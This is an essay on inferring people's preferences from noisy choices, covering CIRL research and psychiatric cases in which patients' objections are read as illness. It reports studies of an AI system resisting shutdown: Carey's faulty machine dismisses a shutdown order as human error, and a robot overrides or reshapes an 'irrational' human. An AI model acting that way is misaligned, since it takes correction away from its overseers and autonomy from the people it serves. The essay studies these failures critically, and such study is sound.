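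A robot that acts on the preferences it infers will never follow certain orders. Suppose the man's reminders have three volumes and he asks for the middle one. If the assistant assumes that his liking for a setting rises or falls in a straight line with loudness, then no weight it gives to loudness can make the middle setting the best. It will choose the loudest or the quietest, however often he asks for the middle.

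### An order that no belief can explain

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the impossible order is the order to shut down. (CIRL is another name for assistance games.) The machine can take a safe option worth 1 to the human or a risky path whose value depends on a number θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the machine considers both equally likely. The risky path is actually worth $2-52\theta$, but in 10 percent of cases a programmer's sign error makes the machine believe it is worth $2+52\theta$. The machine doesn't know that such an error is possible. Partway along the risky path, the human can order the machine to shut down, which is worth 0.

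| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky path, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky path, value in the faulty machine's model | 2 | 54 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down | 0 | 0 |

A machine without the error assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99 percent of the time. It can therefore infer θ from the order, and it takes the safe option when θ is 1.

The faulty machine learns about θ from the same orders, but nothing it learns can change what it does. If θ is 0, the risky path is better than the alternatives, and if θ is 1, the machine calculates that the risky path is better by even more. When the human orders it to shut down, no value of θ makes the order sensible. The machine can only explain the order as one of the human's rare random mistakes, so it ignores it.

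When θ really is 1, this loses 50. A faulty machine meets that value of θ in 5 percent of games, so the human loses an average of 2.5 per game this way. The human can't gain more than 2 from any other game, so the game has a negative expected value whatever orders the human gives, even with the off switch added.

The systems discussed earlier discounted objections because they modeled the person as possibly confused or unreliable, but the machine in this game discounts an order from a human it models as more than 99 percent reliable. Repeating the order wouldn't help, since the machine could become certain of θ and still not stop.

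Carey chose the game's numbers to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often programmers make such errors. The guarantees in Milli and colleagues' paper and in the off-switch game don't cover these errors, because they assume that the machine's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence. One could answer, as Russell did to Yudkowsky, that a sensible prior never rules out the truth. Carey replies that the machine would then have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter", and that no computer can reason over every possible world and goal. Designers will have to use approximations, which may contain the mistake. Carey would rather have a small, separately checked shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

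### Two explanations for the same refusals

A machine cannot avoid this problem by learning its error model from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that watching a person is not enough to determine both what they want and how they go wrong, even if the machine can predict everything they will ever do.

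A person can be modelled as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The machine observes only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely.

Suppose the man refuses his nine o'clock tablet on eight evenings out of ten. Here are four accounts of him:

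| What he wants | How he chooses | Refusals predicted |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid the tablet's side effect of getting him up at night | Sensibly, with a slip one evening in five | 80% |
| The treatment | Sensibly when clear-headed, but he is confused on four evenings in five and then refuses | 80% |
| The treatment | Perversely, usually picking the option he likes less | 80% |
| Nothing in particular | By habit | 80% |

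All four accounts fit the evidence equally well, but they call for different responses. On the first, the assistant should move the tablet. On the second, it should call a doctor about his confusion, and continuing to press the tablet on him might seem justified.

More observations of the same sort don't settle which account is right. If he happily takes the tablet at eight in the morning, the first account looks better, but we can repair the second by supposing that he gets confused only in the evenings. If he also refuses on evenings when he seems alert, we can suppose that his confusion doesn't show. These repairs make the second account more complicated, so it is natural to prefer the simplest account that fits.

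Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simpler accounts of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify what he wants. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function also describes the behaviour they lead to, so no account can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several absurd accounts come very close to that limit, because each adds only a line or two to the description of the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does at every moment. In a third, he is perfectly anti-rational and hates everything he does.

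The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to include which biases the person has, how strong each one is, and when it operates. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of those people would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and present it as a conjecture. They do prove that, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, whatever account is correct has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in the exact opposite way.

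A machine that guesses a person's preferences wrong can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about how the person plans, every policy the machine might follow risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

To get any further, the machine needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. It can't get these from observation alone. Most of them are easy to accept. For example, nearly everyone would rule out the anti-rational man. But the choice between the first two accounts is a real dispute, one that families and doctors have all the time. A machine that decides it is applying an assumption that somebody built in before the man refused anything.

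People's beliefs also make their preferences harder to identify. In a 2017 article on inferring people's values, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may wrongly believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Similarly, a person who walks to a café that has already closed will seem to enjoy walking if the machine assumes that they knew the opening hours.

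People's preferences can also depend on what they believe about the machine. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) considers a rater who compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff edge and a long one well away from it. A rater who trusts the car's driving may prefer the cliff road, and one who doesn't may prefer the detour, though both want to arrive quickly and safely. In a study with human participants, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed which of its behaviours they preferred. The usual formulas for learning from raters don't account for such beliefs, so a system that uses them could mistake distrust of its driving for a preference for longer routes.

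### Learning the biases

The impossibility result assumes only that simpler accounts of people are more likely. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests in simulation how much better a machine can do with a modest additional assumption.

Wrong assumptions about a person's biases can be worse than no assumptions. A student might start a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, then work late into the night and still miss the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that attributes the late nights to a weakness for short-term pleasure may infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

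Shah and colleagues simulated twelve people searching small grid worlds for rewards. One was perfectly rational, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, overconfident or overcautious. Half of them also made random mistakes. The machine received 8,000 demonstrations, inferred what each person wanted, and then planned on that basis. The researchers measured how much of the available reward it obtained.

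A machine that assumed perfect rationality got 67 percent on average, and one that assumed noisy rationality got 80 percent. Two other machines learned the biases from the demonstrations. One was given the person's goals in 7,000 of the tasks, used them to learn how the person planned, and got about 90 percent. The other started by assuming that people are close to rational, adjusted from there, and got 86 percent.

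Another version, which learned goals and biases together without either assumption, got 2.6 percent. Yet it was the best at predicting what people would do. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72 percent of actions correctly in new grids, compared with 64 percent when the same method started from an assumption of near-rationality. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and it shows that predictive accuracy is an unreliable way to judge an error model. An assistant may correctly predict every one of the man's refusals without correctly identifying his reasons.

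The encouraging figures have limitations. The neural network that learned the biases could only approximate planning, which lost a good deal of reward. For the perfectly rational person, an exact planning model got 98 percent and the learned ones about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the networks they had. No real people took part. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different areas of life.

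Like the machine that knew some of the goals, an assistant could start with things nobody doubts the man wants, such as getting his daughter's phone number right. If he often fails at those, the assistant has evidence of confusion that doesn't depend on his refusals. It would still have to assume that he is confused about tablets in the same way as he is about phone numbers.

A machine that accurately models a person's biases can learn more about their preferences than it could if the person were perfectly rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so a machine watching them can't learn which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference. But a machine that mistook the optimist for a rational person would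 conclude that the hole was not much of a deterrent.

### How far a small error spreads

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong conclusions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring goals from behaviour.

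A model that assumes a person is perfectly rational cannot account for any mistakes. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, when an otherwise rational person made random mistakes, the machine that assumed perfect rationality got under 9 percent of the reward, while the one that assumed noisy rationality got 91 percent.

The noisily rational model does better. It will identify what is best for the person if the person takes the best action more often than any other and never rules an action out completely. If the machine also needs to rank the remaining options correctly, the model can be wrong only about the value of β. This agrees with what Milli and colleagues found for the maximum-likelihood robot. A wrong β can still do harm, because a machine in the off-switch game also uses β to decide whether to wait for the person.

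With either model, a slightly wrong discount rate can lead to a badly wrong goal. The discount rate is how much less a person values something for each step it lies in the future. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that a rate close to the true one would lead to a nearly correct goal, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that it need not. The paper measures the distance between two goals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all courses of action identically. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, at which the goals have almost nothing in common.

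Suppose a machine assumes that a man values tomorrow's benefits at 95 percent of today's. It then can't tell whether he is indifferent to an outing or loses 95 points from it today and gains 100 tomorrow, because at that rate the loss and gain cancel out. If he actually values tomorrow's benefits at 90 percent, the second version is a net loss of 5 points. The machine can attribute gains and losses of any size to him as long as they cancel at the assumed rate, so even a tiny error in the rate can leave a remainder that outweighs everything he really cares about.

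Skalse and Abate also prove that two people can behave almost identically and want very different things under the noisily rational model, or any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with goals. A slight error in recording what someone does can therefore lead to a large error about what they want.

Skalse and Abate analyze worst cases, so their results show that large errors are possible but not that they are common. They point out that a machine might avoid these errors if it considers only a restricted set of goals that includes the true one. They recommend using the method cautiously, examining the goals it produces, and perhaps combining it with other kinds of data.

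Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person likes boring tasks is right 99 percent of the time. The correct model, in which the person is working towards a goal, could be right every time, but if a few of its details are wrong, it predicts worse than the false one. A learning algorithm trained only to predict accurately will then select the false model.

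Mistaking a means for an end can be disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an example that has three states. The person spends most of the time in an ordinary state worth 0. To reach the goal, worth 20 in this illustration, the person has to pass through a state worth −1. The person then returns to the ordinary state and waits for another chance. If the wait averages 30 steps, going for the goal every time yields an average of about 0.6 per step.

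Suppose the machine has watched the person repeatedly choose the middle state and has inferred that it is worth 1 instead of −1. The error is small compared with the goal's value of 20, but it makes the machine stay in the middle state forever, because staying appears to earn 1 per step and going on to the goal only about 0.7. The person then loses 1 at every step, which is the worst result possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning from people's choices makes this kind of error when people choose with the future in mind.

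The man takes his tablets so he can breathe well enough to visit his daughter. An assistant that thinks he values the tablets for their own sake might discourage the visit because he tends to miss doses when he travels. When he objects, it will find his behaviour hard to understand, since he has chosen the tablets so many times before.

### Evidence other than choices

If behaviour can't separate the man's wishes from his mistakes, the way he reaches a decision might. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility with an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one very unlikely hand could beat. She makes what looks like a bet that she will win. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob's cards are probably worse. But she would make the same bet if she wanted to flatter Bob by letting him win and had judged from his confident manner that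 he held the unlikely hand.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she bets when those chances are good or poor. But we would need to know what each part of the program represents. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and human brains have no labelled variables.

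We can also ask people why they refuse something. The man can say that the tablet gets him up at night. His answer is more behaviour, and could also be attributed to confusion, but the assistant can check how often he gets up without settling whether he is confused. To treat his explanation as evidence about his wishes, the assistant need only assume that people usually know why they refuse things, which is a much weaker assumption than that they rarely make mistakes.

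People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, and they hope researchers can find a small set that would be enough for a machine. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. An error model based on human judgement will therefore depend on whose judgement is used.

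### The inner rational agent

Economists have a similar dispute. The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s, assumes that people choose rationally, so their choices show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but they note that people who fail to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Behavioural economists have documented many choices that don't fit the theory, such as choices that change when someone describes the same options differently. A common response is to treat these choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly.

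Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this response in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences that don't depend on context, and the shell distorts how the person acts on them. In their view, psychology gives no good reason to believe in such an agent. If a person's choices vary with context, there may be no consistent preferences behind them for an economist to recover.

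The machines in this section also assume that a fixed θ lies behind a person's noisy orders. Suppose the man prefers a morning tablet when he is thinking about last night and an evening tablet when he is thinking about his heart. The assistant will look for one real preference and treat the orders that don't fit it as noise. If Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right, he may not have made up his mind, and the assistant would do better to help him think it through than to work out which orders were mistakes.

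Their criticism is weaker when someone has simply got a fact wrong. The person who walks to a closed café would admit the mistake at the door, and we don't need to believe in an inner rational agent to see it. The same is true of the man if he refuses his tablet because he mistakenly thinks it is someone else's. The difficult cases are those where he knows all the facts and still makes a choice that someone else considers unreasonable.

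Belief in an inner rational agent can also give a machine a reason to take control from the person. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot which serves a person's preferences shouldn't blindly obey someone irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe "the darker side of that argument": such a robot "would take control away from an irrational human". If the robot is sure what the person really wants, and the person pursues it badly, it expects to do better by overriding the person's decisions, or even by changing the person into someone who makes better ones. The person would presumably object, but the robot already attributes those objections to the person's irrational part. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include anything like mental integrity or self-determination, which might count against overriding or changing the person.

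## How patients' objections come to be read as illness

Psychiatrists were separating patients' wishes from the effects of their illnesses long before anyone tried to build a machine that could. Often they are right to do so. A man with delirium who pulls out his drip probably hasn't made a considered decision to refuse treatment. But psychiatrists can detain people and medicate them by force, and when they misjudge someone, they may record that person's protests as further symptoms.

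### Whom doctors believe

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a hearer believe a speaker less than they should. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in 1930s Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man who truthfully denies a rape charge.

A hearer can rely on a stereotype without being unjust, because people need generalisations to judge strangers and many are accurate. A prejudice is a generalisation that survives counter-evidence because the hearer has what Fricker calls an "ethically bad affective investment" in it. If a reliable generalisation misleads a careful hearer, Fricker calls the mistake bad luck. Her example is a man so shy that he avoids eye contact and pauses mid-sentence, as a liar might.

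She also borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between a source of information and an informant. A man who comes in with a wet umbrella is a source of information about the weather, whether or not he speaks, but he is an informant only if he tells you it is raining. *Epistemic injustice in the therapeutic relationship in psychiatry* (Sakakibara, 2023) applies this distinction to the clinic, where a psychiatrist may use what a patient says purely as a sign of the patient's condition. The jury at least treated Robinson as someone making a claim, though they took it to be a lie, whereas a psychiatrist who hears only a symptom no longer asks whether the claim is true.

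Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that people with mental disorders are even more exposed to this injustice than people with physical illnesses. Many are poor or isolated because of their illness, and other people blame them for being ill. Doctors learn to prefer scans and blood tests to what patients tell them, although psychiatry has almost no such tests. Stereotypes about mental illness are also unusually strong, and people may conclude from one delusion that nothing a person with schizophrenia says is credible.

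One of their cases concerns a former nun in her early fifties. Someone working on her house alerted the police, who contacted mental health services. The house had smoke damage but no fire damage. She said she had been burning incense for many years to drive away evil spirits. Doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act, and a psychiatrist and a nurse maintained she had a psychotic illness. During a week on the ward, she didn't try to drive away spirits or start a fire, and she showed no psychotic symptoms. A tribunal decided that her beliefs were compatible with her religion, found no evidence of psychosis, and ended the detention.

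Her explanation for the smoke was also the main evidence against her. The staff could have tested it without deciding whether evil spirits exist. For patients who hear religious voices, *Spiritually significant hallucinations* (Cullinan, Woods and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking family, friends or a faith leader, with the patient's consent, whether the beliefs have changed recently and whether others in the community share them.

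People can lose credibility even when their expertise hasn't changed. *The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts* discusses Richard Lakeman, a mental health professional who had a period of mental distress. He reported that his colleagues took his account of his reactions to a psychotropic drug less seriously than they had taken his word before.

Crichton and colleagues note that experienced patients become reluctant to disclose psychotic symptoms, because disclosure can lead to detention and compulsory medication. If they disclose them anyway, a psychiatrist may conclude that the symptoms must be severe, since the patient couldn't hold them back.

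### Scoring insight

Psychiatrists say that patients lack insight when they don't recognise that they are ill or need treatment. In 1990, the British psychiatrist Anthony David divided insight into awareness of illness, the ability to recognise unusual experiences as products of illness, and compliance with treatment. Interviewers using his scale award points for each. On an earlier questionnaire by Joseph McEvoy and colleagues, patients score higher if they say they have mental problems and need medication.

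There is good evidence that illness can damage self-knowledge. After some strokes, patients deny that an arm is paralysed although anyone can see that it doesn't move, so the denial isn't just a difference of opinion with the doctor. In a World Health Organization study in the 1970s, clinicians recorded poor insight in 97 percent of patients with acute schizophrenia. But a meta-analysis of 40 studies by Mintz, Dobson and Romney (2003) found that the severity of symptoms explained less than a tenth of the variation in insight.

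The scales are partly circular. Suppose two women hear the same voices and both attribute them to schizophrenia. One takes her medication, and the other stops because it leaves her too tired to work. The second woman scores lower on David's scale, although she understands her condition just as well. And if a diagnosis is wrong, a patient who correctly rejects it scores worse than one who gives in. The former nun would have scored badly, and a clinician who then cited her score as a reason to doubt her would be counting the original disagreement twice.

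Some items have this fault less than others. Asking patients whether a voice might come from their own mind is closer to a test of reasoning than asking whether they will take a tablet. The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale (2004) asks people how certain they are of their conclusions and how open they are to correction. It doesn't ask about diagnosis or treatment, so it could be useful for psychiatrists as well as patients to complete.

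*Antipsychotic Discontinuation through the Lens of Epistemic Injustice* (Speyer, Eplov and Roe, 2024) looks at patients who want to stop their medication. It cites a meta-analysis in which antipsychotics reduced the one-year risk of relapse from about 64 to 27 percent. On those figures, the drugs prevent a relapse that year in 37 of every hundred patients, while 27 relapse anyway and 36 would not have relapsed even without them. The paper also reports that about 90 percent of people diagnosed with schizophrenia try to stop within the first few years, and that about a fifth get side effects and no relief. A patient who stops takes a serious risk, but may fully understand it.

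Speyer and colleagues think a vague notion of insight lets clinicians devalue anyone who explains their condition differently or declines the drugs. They add that doctors may mistake withdrawal symptoms for the return of the illness. A patient who says "it's the withdrawal" would then be right but seem to lack insight. The man with the water tablet could be in the same position if his badly timed dose had confused him.

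Assessments of insight also matter in court. In *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, Gurbai, Fitton and Martin (2020) surveyed 412 published judgments from the court in England and Wales that rules on people's capacity to make decisions, and found that insight played a role in 53.

### Freud on the patient's "no"

Sigmund Freud's essay "Constructions in Analysis" (1937) begins with an early charge of circular reasoning. A critic had said that psychoanalysts play by the rule "Heads I win, tails you lose". He meant that they treat a patient's agreement as showing that an interpretation is right, and dismiss disagreement as resistance, which they also take to show that it is right.

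An analyst who really reasoned like this would break the rules of probability. The analyst's confidence after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, must average out to the starting confidence, so if a "yes" would raise it, a "no" must lower it. Suppose an analyst is 60 percent sure that a patient envied a younger brother, expects "yes" and "no" with equal probability, and would be 80 percent sure after a "yes". After a "no", the analyst should be only 40 percent sure.

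Freud replied that analysts don't accept a "yes" at face value either, because a patient may agree out of politeness or to avoid something worse. He gave a "no" even less weight. He thought it was occasionally legitimate dissent but far more often resistance, and that it usually meant the analyst's reconstruction of the patient's past was incomplete. He advised analysts to look instead for indirect confirmation, such as new memories that fit the reconstruction, related associations, or a telling slip. As an example of a slip, he cited a patient who denied finding the fee too high but said that ten "shillings", rather than ten dollars, meant nothing to him.

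Freud's reply is partly right. If patients are equally likely to say "no" whether the analyst is right or wrong, a "no" carries no information, and an analyst who ignores it is consistent. Freud was also right to examine agreement as closely as disagreement, which an AI system fails to do if it discounts a thumbs-down as noise but accepts every thumbs-up.

The indirect evidence favours the analyst too. Freud took "I should never have thought that" as a sign that he had hit on something unconscious. He also held that some patients get markedly worse after a correct reconstruction, while a wrong one leaves them unaffected. So distress counts in the analyst's favour, although people can also become distressed when someone in authority insists on a false story about their childhood. Since the only clear sign of error is that the patient doesn't react, an upset patient has no way to show that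 the analyst is wrong.

The new memories are weak evidence too, because the analyst may have suggested them. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made suggestion central to his criticism of psychoanalysis in the 1980s, and later experiments by Elizabeth Loftus and others led some adults to remember childhood events that had never happened. Freud thought critics greatly exaggerated this danger. He proposed to treat each reconstruction as a conjecture and judge it by the later course of the analysis, but the same analyst would interpret that too.

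### Dissent as a diagnosis in the Soviet Union

Soviet authorities deliberately used psychiatry against dissidents. Psychiatrists declared them ill, and courts sent them to hospitals for indefinite treatment. One diagnosis that made this easy was "sluggish schizophrenia", which the Moscow psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky and his followers described as a slowly developing illness that might never produce hallucinations. Its supposed signs could include stubbornness and "reformist delusions", meaning a conviction that society needed to change.

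Major General Pyotr Grigorenko campaigned for the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported. After his arrest in 1969, a panel of psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where a second panel found him ill and explained that his orderly behaviour and coherent speech were typical of his condition. He remained confined until 1974. He later moved to the United States, where psychiatrists examined him at his request and found no mental illness.

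The second panel counted Grigorenko's composure against him, and it would have done the same with ranting. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the panel had assumed that illness predicts everything a healthy man might do, so a patient couldn't show he was well by behaving differently.

The American psychiatrist Walter Reich, who helped to examine Grigorenko, argued that many Soviet psychiatrists sincerely believed their diagnoses. Open dissent was so dangerous that it looked mad to them, and they had been trained to use a diagnostic category broad enough to include it. The state's motives explain who came before the panels, but such a broad diagnosis could explain much of what the panels concluded, even when their members were sincere. In 1983 the Soviet psychiatric society left the World Psychiatric Association rather than face expulsion. When it rejoined in 1989, its representatives acknowledged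 that political abuse had taken place.

### Rosenhan's study and its critics

In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan published "On Being Sane in Insane Places" in *Science*. He reported that eight healthy people had gone to twelve American hospitals and claimed to hear voices saying "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Every hospital admitted them. They then behaved normally and said the voices had stopped, but staff kept them for an average of 19 days and discharged most of them with a diagnosis of schizophrenia "in remission". When one took notes, nurses recorded that the patient "engages in writing behavior".

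Rosenhan then warned another hospital that fake patients would try to get admitted over the next three months. Of 193 patients, 41 were confidently identified as fakes by at least one member of staff. Rosenhan said he had sent none. On his account, staff who expected impostors began to judge sick people healthy.

The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer objected in 1975 that hospitals very rarely discharged real patients with schizophrenia as "in remission", so doctors who gave that label to the fake patients in David Rosenhan's 1973 study had noticed that they were well. Admitting someone who reports hearing voices is also reasonable.

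The later doubts are more serious. For *The Great Pretender* (2019), the journalist Susannah Cahalan obtained records of Rosenhan's hospital admission. According to them, he told the doctors about much worse symptoms than he published, including suicidal thoughts and using copper pots to shut out the voices. Cahalan traced only one of the other seven participants. She also found a man who had liked his hospital and whose results Rosenhan had left out. The historian Andrew Scull has since called the study a fraud. It remains a vivid illustration of how a label can change the way people interpret ordinary behaviour, but it is worthless as evidence of how often that happens.

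### Patients who later agree

Psychiatrists often have good grounds for overriding a refusal. Sakakibara describes a depressed patient who is too agitated to read a newspaper article but insists that he is cured and can go back to work tomorrow. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* reports that clinicians found patients lacked the capacity to decide in 67 percent of the schizophrenia admissions they assessed, compared with 29 percent for personality disorders. However, they had recorded an assessment for only 14 percent of schizophrenia admissions, probably the more doubtful ones.

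In one study, most patients who regained the ability to decide about their treatment later agreed with the decisions doctors had made for them. In 2006 and 2007, researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London interviewed 200 people soon after admission and judged that 115 of them couldn't make the main decision about their treatment. They interviewed 94 of these again, at discharge or after a month. Thirty-five had regained the ability to decide, and 29 of them (83 percent) said doctors had made the right decisions on their behalf. Of the 21 who had been compulsory patients, 19 agreed that doctors had decided for them when they needed it.

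This is strong evidence against treating every overridden refusal as an injustice. Most of these people could later say that someone else had needed to decide while they were ill.

Agreement was much lower among the 59 who hadn't regained capacity. Of the 49 who could answer, 20 thought the decisions had been right. Across both groups, 58 percent of those who answered approved. Continuing illness could explain the lower approval among patients without capacity, but they also had reasonable grounds for complaint because the treatment had not yet worked for them.

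The 83 percent may be somewhat inflated. Patients may have approved in the hope of going home sooner, although the researchers stressed their independence from the clinical team. Accepting that they have been ill also helps patients pass an assessment of capacity, so those who passed were already more likely to agree with their doctors. In another British study, which did not assess capacity, only 40 percent of patients thought a year after their involuntary admission that it had been justified.

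### When a psychiatrist may hear a symptom

Sakakibara proposes three conditions for treating what a patient says as a symptom. The psychiatrist must have objective grounds beyond the diagnosis, must act for the patient's benefit, and must treat as few of the patient's statements as possible this way. A patient with delusions about spies, for example, may still report a drug's side effects accurately.

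The legal scholar Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, once went to an emergency room with an unusual and severe headache. The doctor learned of her diagnosis, assumed the headache was part of a psychotic episode and sent her home, although she was bleeding around the brain. Sakakibara points out that the doctor had no grounds for this assumption other than the diagnosis, and didn't even arrange care for the supposed psychotic episode.

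In a case that Sakakibara judges differently, police brought a young man with schizoaffective disorder to hospital after he threatened someone he accused of abusing a relative. His speech was pressured, he believed the television was referring to him, and he had other ideas of persecution. The psychiatrist took the accusation for a delusion and had him detained, but the accusation was true. Sakakibara considers the mistake bad luck, because the signs of illness were real and the threat left no time for enquiries. That seems fair to the psychiatrist, but the threat was a reason to act whether or not the abuse had happened. The staff could have kept him from attacking anyone and left the accusation open until someone checked it.

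Sakakibara compares hearing a patient's words as a symptom to making a surgical incision, after which the surgeon must close the wound. The psychiatrist should explain to the patient why their words can't be taken at face value, discuss this at length, and involve them in working out what is wrong. Even patients who are mistaken about their condition can ask questions about it.

### The case against the charge of injustice

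Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, argue that critics apply the concept of epistemic injustice to psychiatry too freely. They reason that a doctor is wrong to let race or gender influence whether they believe a patient's report of pain, because neither has any bearing on whether the patient is telling the truth. But a psychiatric diagnosis often affects what someone can reliably report, so asking psychiatrists to disregard it would mean asking them to ignore evidence.

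They also say that a handful of cases can't show how psychiatrists usually behave, and that the bad cases already fail ordinary standards. A skilled clinician should be able to tell unusual religious beliefs from psychosis, so the treatment of the former nun was poor practice, and calling it injustice adds nothing. Psychiatrists also revise their judgments about whom to believe. If a new patient says he is Elon Musk's son, they will doubt it, but they will also call relatives and check records, and will probably find out whether it is true.

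Kious and colleagues' strongest example is a depressed man in an emergency department who denies having tried to kill himself. His blood contains a nearly toxic level of a common painkiller, and he has marks around his neck. If a psychiatrist believed him out of respect, he could die. Kious and colleagues worry that psychiatrists who fear seeming unjust will feel obliged to act as though they believe everything patients tell them.

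That example doesn't count against Crichton and colleagues, who ask doctors to believe patients "unless there is good reason not to do so". The marks on the man's neck are a good reason, and they don't depend on what he says. A reply on the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare project's blog (2023) points out that patients still report these injustices despite the existing standards, and adds that some of those standards may be part of the problem. An insight scale that scores agreement may be one such standard.

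Neither side can say how common the injustice is. According to Lavalle, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences*, empirical research on it among people with psychosis is still scarce, and nobody has systematically reviewed that research. They have begun such a review, but their October 2026 publication contains only the plan, not results. They ask whether some loss of credibility reflects the illness itself, since impaired reality testing is part of how doctors define psychosis. For now, Kious and colleagues are right that the published cases may be unusual, but they have no figures showing that good practice is the norm.

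### A patient's word against a risk score

American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. More than twenty of these databases include NarxCare, a commercial program from Bamboo Health that scores each patient's risk from opioids. Pozzi (2023) argues in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* that doctors treat these scores as a measure of the patient's trustworthiness.

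Her example is a woman called Kathryn, whose endometriosis causes severe abdominal pain. In July 2020 a hospital gave her opioids, but because of her scores it discharged her after a few days, while she was still unwell. Her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, and pharmacies refused to serve her. Kathryn knew that she had never misused drugs. She eventually worked out that the likely cause was her sick pets' strong medication, but she found no way to clear her record.

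A companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023), describes how innocent facts can raise a score. Someone in a rural area travels a long way to a pharmacy, and someone with a complicated illness sees several doctors. Both look like "doctor shopping", which means visiting many doctors to collect prescriptions. Neither patients nor their doctors can add the explanation to the system.

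Bamboo Health says doctors should never use a score as the sole reason to refuse medication. But a doctor who prescribes to a flagged patient risks being labelled an overprescriber and losing their licence, while the patient bears the consequences of a wrong refusal. In interviews, some doctors said they looked at the report without telling the patient, and others said they confronted patients with it and refused to prescribe. Patients who don't know about the score can't dispute it, and those who learn of it in a confrontation are already suspected of lying before they can respond.

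Kathryn's denial could not have helped her much. People usually deny misusing opioids whether or not they do, so a denial barely changes the odds that someone is misusing them. Her explanation about her pets could have changed those odds, because a call to the vet would have settled the matter whether or not the doctor trusted her. But someone would have had to ask her for that explanation.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model behind the scores from documentation that Bamboo Health released in September 2023. They found that it was a basic logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a few inputs into a probability. The inputs include the dose and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies. The features they rebuilt do not include criminal history or past sexual abuse, which Pozzi lists among the factors.

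Wang and colleagues trained their versions on millions of Californian prescription records and on a national set of insurance claims. The documentation reports a precision of 75 percent, meaning that three out of four flagged patients had the outcome the model predicted. The precision of the rebuilt models ranged from 1 to 32 percent. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that Bamboo Health's figure is false, and no outsider can check it. The researchers had to predict different outcomes, such as whether a patient later received medication for opioid addiction, and the company may use steps it hasn't disclosed.

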